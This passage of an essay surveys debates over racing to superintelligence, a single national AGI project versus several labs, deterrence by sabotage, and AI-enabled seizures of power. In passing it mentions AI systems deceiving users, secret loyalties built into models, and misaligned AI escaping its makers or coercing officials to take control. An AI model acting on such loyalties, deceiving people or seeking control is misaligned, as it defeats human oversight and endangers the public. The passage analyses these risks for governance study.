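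He also wants a lawful chain of command. He argues that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that democracies do not let company executives command nuclear weapons. Courts, elections and military norms have restrained governments for centuries, he writes, while the special arrangements for governing AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, which reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, days after its board dismissed him in November 2023.

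Aschenbrenner names generals' refusal to follow illegal orders as one restraint. But he warns that the head of a private lab could stage a coup without any help from employees, because AI would already have replaced most of them. A president with an army of obedient AI systems would not need the generals either. Aschenbrenner would keep Congress informed and have the Senate confirm the project's key officials, whereas in the 1940s even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He admits that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks would operate. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), one later attempt to fill in such details, identifies seven safety features to reduce the risks if the US government takes direct control of AGI development.

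Aschenbrenner's remaining reason is that a national project would have more time to make its systems safe. Suppose, for illustration, that the best American lab is three months ahead of the next American lab and two years ahead of any Chinese one. If the leader stops for a year to work on safety, its domestic competitors overtake it. A merged American project could stop for the same year and still be a year ahead of China. He doubts that regulation could achieve the same thing, because officials might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run, weighing ambiguous safety tests against reports of Chinese progress. He isn't confident that a government project would make such decisions well, but he thinks startups would do worse.

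This argument works if the people in charge are willing to slow down when they are ahead. That might be hard for a project that politicians had created to beat China, since any delay would look like a failure at its main task. Whether a merger gains time also depends on how it affects China's efforts and how well it stops leaks. Forethought later examined both questions when it compared one project with several.

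### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its first recommendation is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also tell the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, which would require suppliers to fill those orders first.

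Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on how economic relations with China affect national security. All twelve commissioners approved the 2024 report. They chose ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important and put this one at the top. Congress can ignore the recommendations. Axios (2025) reported a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China, but also that the Trump administration and Congress did not intend to regulate the AI industry much.

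The proposal is less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. It would use contracts and priority supplies to help several companies go faster, without merging them or placing their research under military command. The Commission also defines AGI loosely, first as a system at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and then as one that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. The second definition is close to what Bostrom means by superintelligence. The recommendation does not address alignment or who would control the system once the United States had it. It therefore keeps Aschenbrenner's urgency but omits his main justifications, which were guarding the technology and having time to make it safe.

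### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had argued in October 2024 that democracies as a group must be ahead when powerful AI arrives. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine and development. But he sees no strong reason to believe that AI will favour democracy, because it is likely to improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats rely on.

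His plan is an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. A coalition of democracies would protect its supply of chips, expand its AI systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the same offer than competing. Amodei calls the best result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up.

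Amodei's coalition would be less centralised than Aschenbrenner's project, because it would include many governments and its companies could remain private and separate. But if its members acted together and kept a lasting advantage over everyone else, they could come close to being a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though one whose members hold elections. The members could restrain one another, a safeguard that a single government's project would lack, but it would be weak if one member owned nearly all the chips.

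In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, the political analyst Anders Corr (2025) welcomed the plan and urged the G7 and NATO to set up a joint task force within months. In his account, China would receive AI-enhanced goods and services if it ended its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would press for democracy. But the Chinese leaders who would have to accept this offer could see it as a plan to remove them. The offer might still appeal to smaller countries, but with Beijing the strategy would have to rely mostly on military pressure.

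Amodei later paid more attention to the harm the coalition could do to itself by using AI. According to The Decoder, he wrote in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This limit is sensible, but a coalition will be under pressure to relax it when racing an opponent that does not accept it.

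### An arms race or a suicide race

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on AI safety, criticized the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if the West races to build AGI, China almost certainly will too, and that both will neglect safety in order to win. He called this a suicide race because both sides lose massively as soon as either builds AGI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

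Tegmark's claim depends on AGI arriving before anyone knows how to control it. He notes that estimates of the time until AGI had shortened sharply, while aligning it had proved harder than many researchers expected. Most practical alignment work trained language models not to say harmful things, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views, without changing what he wants. Tegmark challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and thinks any company claiming to have a secret one would be lying. A company that lost the race would prefer its competitor's AGI to be under control, so it should want everyone to have the plan. This argument may underrate commercial motives, since a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably would also make a better product.

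Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help people achieve specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Countries would set safety standards for AI as they already do for medicines and aircraft. AGI would not be allowed until its makers could give a numerical guarantee of safety, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. He thinks each country would adopt such standards for its own protection. Once the United States and China had done so, they could press the rest of the world to follow.

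A commenter on the post explained why people who agree on many of the facts still disagree about racing. The commenter suggested that Amodei might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent, but the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75 per cent. Only the first range has some basis in Amodei's public statements. Corr reports that in 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. But someone who held both estimates could sincerely see a dangerous race as the smaller risk. Tegmark considers it highly unlikely that anyone will solve the control problem in time, so for him the danger of a Chinese victory hardly matters, because neither country would win.

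### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford, argues against racing without relying on Tegmark's pessimism about alignment. It accepts the assumptions of those who want to race and tries to show that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

The main assumption is that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. That advantage would require a sudden leap in AI ability, because rivals could copy a gradual improvement or interfere with it. It would also require a superintelligence that can defeat nuclear deterrence, for instance by making an enemy's missiles useless. The other assumption is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. If China did not know what superintelligence could do, it would not be racing to build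 it.

The earliest danger is war. If China and Russia expect an American superintelligence to neutralise their nuclear deterrents, they will see the project as a threat to their existence. They would have to act before it was finished. A nuclear war would be as bad for them as losing the race, but they might hope that a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to build such systems in which the states that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

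They consider three ways of avoiding this and find none convincing. America's adversaries might not realise what is happening, but then there is no reason to race. The project might be secret, but that is hard to imagine when it needs vast amounts of electricity, many buildings and many researchers. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning and so not attack, but this would mean a close race with no time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either. If spies can steal the research, America loses its lead. Soviet spies obtained much of the Manhattan Project's research in this way. If spies can't steal it, China's remaining option is to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

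Even if the United States avoids war, it might lose control of the AI it builds. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it is both more likely and more damaging if the AI would provide a decisive advantage. A system that can defeat every army on Earth could also defeat its makers. And a project can pull far enough ahead to dominate only if its AI improves extremely fast, perhaps because AI has begun to automate AI research. Safety methods that worked on one version might then fail on another a few weeks later. The race would also add pressure to move staff and computing power from safety work to building the next system.

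The last danger is concentrated power within America, and it applies even if the AI obeys its operators. A weapon that gives America a decisive advantage over China also gives the few Americans who control it a decisive advantage over other Americans. They might be a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, and any of them could stage a coup far more easily. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a good soldier refuses an illegal command. Designing such a system would take political thought and public debate, and a fast, secret project would allow little of either. The project might therefore end liberal democracy in America, which its supporters want to protect from an authoritarian victor.

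Some of these arguments are weaker for some states than for others. Losing democracy would not deter the Chinese Communist Party, although its leaders might fear that whoever ran the project would replace them. It might not deter an American president who expected to control the superintelligence either. Katzke and Futerman treat a state as a single actor that wants to survive, which leaves out the possibility that the people deciding whether to race could gain personally.

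### Trust or a prisoner's dilemma

Even if racing is disastrous, states might be unable to avoid it. They could be in a prisoner's dilemma, like the arms race that Bostrom hoped a singleton could end. Each state would then do better by racing, whatever the other did, as in these invented scores.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 12 |
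| **A races** | A 12, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Katzke and Futerman think a state that races alone would score far less than 12 because of the dangers they describe. In their example, it scores 2.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A races** | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A now does best by holding back if B does, but is still slightly better off racing if B races. Both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, and both states prefer the first. Each might still race because it fears that the other will. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

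The scores determine how much trust is enough. Suppose A believes that B will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if 10p is greater than 1 + p, so p must be above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Even imperfect inspections could give each side that much confidence.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, A would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that B will hold back. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis still holds if states have only a mild preference for mutual restraint. They are right that both holding back would remain a stable outcome, but reaching it would take much better inspections. The scores in the table are only an illustration. A government that believes it can control a superintelligence and win without a war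 will score a lone victory well above 10, and will think it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a government concerned only with its survival would race. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so it builds, despite the 10 per cent chance of threatening human survival. If inspections convinced it that the chance of China building one was below 10 per cent, the same reasoning would favour not building.

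Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such inspections. Arms control often fails because a state cannot prove that it is keeping an agreement without revealing military secrets, but they argue that a superintelligence project would be easier to check than ordinary military AI because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites or needed much less computing power. Such a project is also harder to tell from civilian work than they suggest, because companies train general-purpose systems for paying customers in the same large data centres. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In both papers, the main obstacle is what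 governments believe, which an inspection treaty alone may not change.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, also expected rivals to resist a bid for dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), they proposed using that resistance to keep the peace. If one state seemed close to a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack the power stations that supply the data centres, and as a last resort bomb the data centres themselves.

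A state that expects all this has much less reason to make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate. They think the great powers are already in roughly this position. They therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI, whose supporters assume that China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of a catastrophe, without trying to prevent it. They also propose keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and investing in America's own chip industry. If their scheme worked, no state could become a singleton by winning the race, and the world would remain multipolar without a treaty.

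Specialists soon questioned whether the scheme would work. In April 2025, David Abecassis, writing for MIRI, described changes he thought it needed to meet the conditions for deterrence.

One problem is knowing when to act. No single event, comparable to a missile launch, shows that an AI project is about to produce a superintelligence. Much of the progress comes from better algorithms, which satellites cannot see. A rival might strike too early, at a harmless commercial system, or too late. If AI abilities jump as suddenly as the argument for a decisive advantage requires, a rival might have only weeks to notice.

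MAIM is also a milder threat than mutual assured destruction, because the state would lose a project that it could begin again, perhaps underground or spread over many sites, rather than its whole society. If each act of sabotage had a 90 per cent chance of success, a state that tried five times would still have about a 41 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A state might consider the attempts worthwhile if success would bring it supremacy.

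Bombing a data centre in another country would also be an act of war, and the attacker would have to believe that a nuclear power would not retaliate. If the target doubts that its rivals would take that risk, the threat will not deter it, and if it has misjudged them, the result is war. Defenders of the scheme can answer that this danger exists without their proposal too, and that states would handle it better if they agreed in advance what would provoke an attack and kept data centres far from cities. This is a good argument for talks between the powers. But if they agreed on which projects to forbid and let each other check, they would already have most of the treaty that Katzke and Futerman recommend.

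### Badly guarded labs and a race already under way

Advocates of a national project have a strong reply, which is that the present arrangement is worse. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. If so, leaving AI to private companies does not avoid a race, because the companies are already competing with each other and China can follow them cheaply by stealing their work. The companies might then face the pressure of a race with no lead that would let them slow down for safety, and no public control over the people in charge.

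The claim about espionage comes from people who favour a government project, and outsiders can't easily check it. But it matters even if it is partly wrong, because companies with ordinary commercial security are unlikely to keep out a determined intelligence service for long. Katzke and Futerman's objection that good security would invite attack is weaker here, because it applies only to a project that is both secure and close to a decisive advantage. Until then, better security at the labs would slow theft without inviting attack.

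Advocates add that China is already racing, so the United States has no choice but to race. If they are right, Katzke and Futerman's own table supports them, because it shows that a state that is sure its rival is racing should race too. The dispute therefore depends on how likely China is to hold back, and in 2024 there was little evidence of a Chinese crash programme. Aschenbrenner wrote only that China seemed likely to launch a formidable AGI effort within the next few years. The introduction to the Commission's report lists AI with batteries, aviation and robotics among the industries that Beijing subsidises, but describes no Chinese project to build AGI. A country can want a strong AI industry without trying to reach superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman point out that most American policymakers also wanted a general technological lead but had not yet committed to that race.

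US announcements will affect whether China races. In the trust dilemma, each side watches the other for signs that it has stopped holding back, and a US programme with "racing" in its official purpose would be a very clear sign. Even if China was not racing in 2024, such a programme might have persuaded it to start.

The government could improve security without sending that signal. It could vet researchers, help companies detect spies and guard the largest data centres, while leaving open whether anyone should build a superintelligence. The need for security directly supports only measures like these, though Aschenbrenner treats it as enough to justify a single government project. The case for merging the labs has to rest on his other reasons, the chain of command and the time for safety, and both depend on how far the people running the merged project could be trusted with it.

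## One Western AGI project or several: the argument from concentrated power

Aschenbrenner wanted to merge the American labs because one project would be easier to guard and would have room to slow down near the end. In Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published weeks after the Commission's report, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar weighed those advantages against the danger of giving one organisation so much power. Davidson did the original thinking, and Hadshar helped to develop and write the note. Forethought labelled it rough and updated it in March 2025.

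They use "centralising" to mean either merging all existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader. Both would need heavy involvement by the US government. "Western" means American in practice, because they expect AGI to arrive too soon for anyone outside the United States and China to build it. They count Google DeepMind as American, since most of its data centres are there. Davidson later added that a world counts as centralised only if a single project does all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. Under that definition, five companies working under strict licences would still be five projects.

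### Racing at home and with China

A merged project would have no domestic rivals to race, but Davidson and Hadshar think the gain for safety might be small, because teams inside one project can also race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition sometimes gives companies reasons to work on safety too. They look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, and may sell more if customers can tell which product is safer.

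Merging the Western labs could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling every lab's chips should speed up American progress. A longer lead would let the United States pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Davidson and Hadshar think safety work is most valuable. But China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could also slow the merged project. If a merger added six months to a two-year lead and China's response took away nine, the United States would have less time to pause than before.

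Governments can also act only on how large they believe the lead is. An American president who wrongly thinks China is three months behind will race as if it were true.

### Three routes to concentrated power

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, though not about how much. They describe three ways it would do so.

Merging the Western AGI projects would create one with more chips, money and researchers than any single lab has now. It would also remove the project's competitors, who would be its best-informed critics. Few outsiders can tell whether an AI system has a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Engineers at a rival lab have the skill to find one and a commercial reason to publicise it. After a merger, most people with that skill would work for the organisation they ought to be checking. Davidson and Hadshar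 admit that competition can also make secret loyalties harder to detect, because a fierce race gives a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would expose them.

Outsiders would also get less access to advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell good products cheaply to keep their customers, whereas a monopolist could sell an older model at a high price and keep the newest for itself. One commenter on the forum version of the note replied that people could wait a few more years for the benefits. Davidson answered that he was worried about the power imbalance between those with the technology and those without it, which could have lasting effects. If the project's managers alone had AI that could do the work of thousands of lawyers, analysts and campaigners, any courts, newspapers or opposition parties that resisted them would have to do so without it.

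Finally, the project would merge with the government. Any AGI developer will probably work closely with Washington, but officials have limited time and, as Davidson and Hadshar point out, there is only one president. A single project could get all of that attention, while six labs would have to share it. It would also gain the state's resources, and the project and the government would become less able to restrain each other. Aschenbrenner had treated closeness to the government as a safeguard, but that works only if officials want to restrain the project. If officials want to misuse the AI themselves, an independent company with its own lawyers and public following is a better safeguard than another office that reports to them.

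How much a merger would concentrate power depends on how concentrated power would become without one. If one of six labs pulled far ahead, the other five would do little to check its power. Davidson and Hadshar also describe a case, to which they give little weight, in which merging spreads power. If separate American labs would advance so fast that the United States came to dominate the world, a slower merged project might let China keep up.

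### Rules and rivals

A well-designed single project might avoid some of these dangers. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The law could require the project to publish its risk analyses, and could forbid it to lobby, buy advertisements or invest in the media.

They think these checks would be weaker than competition between several projects, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". If one of five companies doubles its prices, its customers can leave the same week without anyone enforcing a rule. With a single project, somebody would have to notice the violation, complain and persuade the government to act against its own partner. A frightened government could also suspend the rules in an emergency. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once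 it had enormous power, and say they have seen no plan that comes close to answering this.

Competition depends on policy too, because a government that can merge the labs can end the competition between them. But a merger is public, and wealthy companies can fight it in court and in Congress, while a project can quietly stop following an internal rule. The more serious weakness of competition is that customers and rivals can punish only what they can see. Competition would do little to stop five labs from all helping the same president.

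One of Davidson and Hadshar's suggestions combines the two arrangements. A single project would do only pre-training and safety testing, and would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Customers could then choose between companies, but one organisation would still have the most capable model before anyone else.

### Is one project safer from theft?

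A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, more money for each, and help from the government's own specialists. But it is also a more attractive target, and China might attack it earlier, before its defences were ready. Davidson and Hadshar also compare three labs of 100 people each with a national project that has grown to 1,000, which would have more than three times as many people who could leak something.

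Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, disagreed with them about this in the comments, using made-up numbers to explain why. Suppose a spy agency has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from one central project. If there are three labs and the agency must divide its effort, its chance against each might fall to 33 per cent, but its chance of succeeding at least once would be 70 per cent. By the same arithmetic, three labs are at least as safe as the central project only if the chance against each is about 21 per cent or less.

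Scher also pointed out that several labs can check one another only if their systems are about equally capable, and in that case stealing from the worst-guarded lab is nearly as useful as stealing from a central project. People on Davidson and Hadshar's side of the thread replied that security needs to be good enough, not the best possible. One of them expected that the government could bring two to five projects up to level four, and perhaps five, of a common five-level security scale. If so, Scher's arithmetic matters much less, because the chance of a successful theft from each lab would be small.

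Another commenter argued that a model of a given ability is equally worth stealing no matter who built it, so a merger could only help. Davidson and Hadshar's side replied that if the US government pooled all its resources, that alone would convince Beijing that AGI was decisive and that America meant to dominate. The commenter answered that a merger might be for safety instead, and would then look different. Davidson and Hadshar's side thought this much less likely, because so much American rhetoric was already about beating China.

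Overall, they think weights would be harder to steal from one project, but that thieves would also try harder. They expect a single project to help more against terrorists and weaker states than against China, which has the skill and the extra motive to steal them.

### A best guess with many conditions

Davidson and Hadshar call it "very unclear" whether centralising Western AGI development would be good or bad, and argue that no one should be very confident that it would be good. Their best guess is that it would be "probably net bad", because the resulting concentration of power seems large and the benefits doubtful. They expect a merger to intensify the race with China, and think regulation could handle much of the racing at home.

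They also say they would change their minds if the government could secure one project but not five, if regulation failed to restrain competing labs, if China had too few chips to respond to a merger, or if somebody designed a single project that could not abuse its power. They did not model how the risks trade off, and they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many of their readers did.

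They think that how well either arrangement is carried out matters much more than whether there is one project or several. A single project could be an unaccountable monopoly run by friends of the president or a closely supervised public body. Several projects could work under clumsy rules that waste safety researchers' time or under rules that reliably prevent disasters. They concede that the good versions of both depend on a competent US government. That weakens their case somewhat, because someone who distrusts the government too much to let it run one project must still rely on it to regulate and protect several.

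One commenter went further and wanted to drop the question of how many projects there should be, because the president and a few advisers will settle it, while lower-level officials, who have more time to listen, will work out how a project operates. Another also went further, and thought that any project launched under Donald Trump would be run by someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers, and that this outweighed every general argument for it.

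### More projects, more draws

Scher's main objection was that the note left out an argument based on Bostrom's urn of inventions. In this argument, each project that builds an AGI draws a ball from the urn, and some balls are misaligned AIs. One bad ball might be enough for a catastrophe, so humanity should draw as few as possible, even if the labs are not racing.

The argument depends on attack being easier than defence, since otherwise good AIs could contain the bad ones. Scher thinks attack is easier, because people die easily and an AI that threatened the families of a few important officials might gain control without killing many people. He also cites the 8 per cent of American presidents whom assassins have killed in office, which shows that determined attackers can reach well-guarded individuals but is weak evidence about whole populations. He thinks an aligned AI that arrived three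 months before a misaligned one would not help much. The defences he expects to work, such as controlling who may use advanced computing hardware, are forms of central control. He would prefer a single careful process that inspects each new AI and uses the aligned ones to improve the odds that the next is aligned.

Davidson and Hadshar considered including this debate but decided it would make the note too complicated. Their side replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that a misaligned AI with no rivals is worse than one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson added that "one good apple" might save the bunch. One responsible lab could find an alignment method and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to dangerous systems. It could also show that a safe lab can make money, which would leave the others without an excuse.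 He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

Scher doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors, and thought that evidence of danger would help mainly by prompting the government to stop everyone, which he considered a kind of centralisation. Davidson's preference for several projects is right if two aligned AIs can hold off three misaligned ones. If they can't, five projects of which three have failed are certain to end in disaster, while a single project has a 40 per cent chance of being aligned. Davidson expected the balance to change over time. He thought aligned AIs would win by a large margin for the next few years, but that misaligned ones might win once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

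### Accidents against seizures

A simple calculation shows how much the two sides' assumptions matter. In Scher's example, each project has a 5 per cent risk of misalignment. Assuming for now that the risks are independent and that any misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, five projects carry a total risk of about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with 5 per cent for one project. Merging therefore removes about 18 percentage points of accident risk, so one project is worse only if it adds more than that in equally bad "seizure risk", the risk that a small group uses the AI to take permanent control.

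That is a demanding threshold. But Scher called the draws only "somewhat independent", and there are good reasons to expect labs to fail together. They train their systems in similar ways, read the same research and hire each other's staff. An unnoticed flaw in the standard method of alignment would probably affect all of them. Suppose that each project still has a 5 per cent risk, but that with some probability all five succeed or fail together, and otherwise their risks are independent.

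| Chance that the five share one fate | Accident risk, five projects | Accident risk, one project | Extra seizure risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.6% | 5% | 17.6 points |
| 50% | 13.8% | 5% | 8.8 points |
| 80% | 8.5% | 5% | 3.5 points |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

If the labs always share one fate, a merger prevents no accidents, and any added seizure risk makes it a mistake.

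Aligned AIs at rival labs could lower the threshold too. If the risks are independent but other labs' AIs contain the damage from half of all failures, five projects have a total risk of about 12 per cent, and the threshold falls to 7 points. This can't simply be combined with the previous adjustment, because when every lab fails together, no aligned AI is left to contain the damage.

Davidson and Hadshar's own estimate also implies a low threshold for rejecting a merger. If the whole risk from misalignment is 10 per cent and comes from five independent projects, each contributes about 2 per cent, so merging them would remove at most about 8 points. Someone who expects a much higher total has far more to gain from a merger, which explains much of the disagreement in the comments. One commenter argued that the note's conclusion depends on a low chance of AI takeover, because which humans hold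 power matters only if humans hold it at all.

These figures hold only if the number of projects doesn't change how careful each one is. If racing raises the risk at each of five labs to 8 per cent, their combined risk rises to 34 per cent and the threshold to 29 points. If a merger provokes China and the single project hurries, doubling its risk to 10 per cent, the threshold falls to about 13 points.

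The thresholds in the table also depend on the assumption that a permanent seizure of power is as bad as a fatal accident. The commenter who raised AI takeover would prefer almost any human group in charge to a permanent loss of human control. The reply from Davidson and Hadshar's side was that this isn't obvious, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. Someone who thinks a permanent seizure is half as bad as a fatal accident would need to double every threshold. The 20 points that Caplan added to his estimate for a world with only one country would exceed even the highest threshold in the table, but his estimate was about the number of countries over a thousand years, not six American labs under one president.

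### What if one project is slower?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the note had missed the most important consideration, namely that centralising would probably slow progress a lot. The note did mention bureaucracy, but as a drawback that would shrink America's lead. For someone who thinks alignment needs more time, the same delay is a reason to merge the projects. Davidson conceded this and called the position reasonable, though he doesn't favour a general loss of competence as a way of gaining time, since bureaucracy would slow the safety researchers too.

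Commenters disagreed about the historical evidence. The Manhattan Project was a centralised government programme that moved fast, but Wentworth pointed out that almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before it, so it is better evidence about the effect of funding than about the effect of merging. He preferred the example of nuclear fusion, which many groups worked on in the 1960s, learning quickly. Then supporters of one design, the doughnut-shaped reactor called a tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century, and progress became very slow. Others thought that fusion had needed better magnets and electronics, in which case the difficulty led to centralisation, rather than the reverse. Someone else replied that about half of today's fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s, which suggests that the field had neglected them. Fusion also never had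 private companies spending vast sums to be first, as AI does, so merging the AI labs would be a larger change.

A merged project might still go faster, because it would have everyone's chips and, as a monopoly, could charge high prices and pay researchers less. But a commenter argued that thousands of small decisions about hiring, debugging and research priorities determine a lab's speed, and that one project would probably make them less well than the best of several competitors. For safety, a project's speed may matter less than whether it can stop when it finds something alarming. Several people thought a single project could stop more easily because it would have fewer people to persuade. Davidson and Hadshar's side agreed, but a project in a race with China might not want to stop.

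### Is one project inevitable?

Some people favour a merger because they think it will happen anyway, so it is better to start early and do it well. Davidson and Hadshar agree that if a single project is coming, early work on its design would help. But they deny that a single project is inevitable, and they answer three arguments that it is.

Rising training costs would reduce the number of AGI projects, but not necessarily to one. If training an AGI costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the market evenly and each make a $25 billion profit. With an even split, a second company would lose money only if total revenue were less than twice the training cost. American law also discourages monopolies.

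A lab that automates AI research might improve its systems so fast that it gains a decisive strategic advantage. Davidson and Hadshar take this very seriously but think governments could prevent it. Governments could appoint outside inspectors to oversee the leading lab and require it to sell cheap access to models near its best. They could also require it to sell other labs the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, which would limit its lead. Davidson and Hadshar think such measures could make the risk very low if governments carried them out well. But governments would have to do so while the lab was becoming the most powerful company in history, which makes this the least convincing of Davidson and Hadshar's answers.

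National security concerns might lead the government to take over AGI development. Davidson and Hadshar reply that it can be closely involved through defence contracts and partnerships without merging the labs. A commenter who expected Washington to take control before AGI became transformative also thought it wouldn't merge the labs, partly because the incoming Trump administration believed a merger would slow them down. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) argues that even if progress is fast, a single firm won't build AGI, contrary to the common picture.

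Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a large enough leap in AI ability could turn the first successful project into a de facto world government. This possibility strengthens the case for having a group of democratic governments run the project, though the note doesn't recommend that overall. It compares possible owners of the first project, not different numbers of projects, so it doesn't withdraw the 2024 guess. But if the first lab to succeed rules the world, having four others close behind is little protection, so the earlier case for several projects relies heavily on measures like compulsory weight-sharing.

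### Two projects, or six

Davidson's view shifted in 2025. He had hoped that customers would reward companies for safer AI. That spring, Scher observed that several companies had released models that lied blatantly, and that people, himself included, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was evidence against his hope, but only slight evidence for a merger, because he didn't expect an ordinary government project to do much better. Other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He concluded that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

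The urn arithmetic gives some support to having more than one project, but only a few. If each project independently carries a 5 per cent risk of an accident, the total risk is about 26 per cent with six projects, about 10 per cent with two and 5 per cent with one. Going from six to two removes more than three-quarters of the risk that a full merger would remove, and it leaves one rival with the skill to expose a secret loyalty. However, two labs could collude much more easily than six, especially if both depended on the same government for contracts and security. Forethought's list of Davidson's later publications includes work on coups, the speed of AI progress and how AI systems should behave, but no title about how many projects there should be.

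## How a few people could seize power with obedient AI, 2025 to 2026

Davidson and Hadshar valued rival labs partly because a rival's engineers could find a secret loyalty in another lab's AI and would want to publicise it. In 2025 Forethought's researchers turned to a danger that could arise inside any lab, however many labs there are. Longtermists had long known that an aligned AI could serve someone with bad aims. The newer argument is that obedient AI would also free such people from needing others' cooperation, which has been the main check on them.

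### Why rulers have needed help

Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always depended on the cooperation of people who can withhold it, such as soldiers who refuse to fire, clerks who lose the paperwork and taxpayers who hide their money. Ball leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team and wrote the essay to launch its blog, though the views are his own and not the company's. If robots could police the streets, software could run the ministries and data centres could bring in the revenue, a ruler would no longer have to bargain with the public. Ball thinks no amount of growth or scientific discovery would be worth losing that bargain.

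The bargain could lapse even in a country that keeps its constitution. 80,000 Hours points out that democratic governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies supplied nearly all the tax, that reason would disappear. People would still vote, but an election every four years has little effect on a technology that changes every few weeks. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar makes a similar point about courts and legislatures, which developed over centuries to restrain people working at human speed. She sees no guarantee that they will restrain someone with a vast and very fast AI workforce. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that humanity could lose its influence in this way without anyone seizing power.

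An aligned superintelligence might help to solve many of the problems that AI creates, but Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists agreements to share power as something people must work on before AI starts to improve very quickly. Whoever is far ahead by then will have much less reason to sign one.

### Three ways to command without supporters

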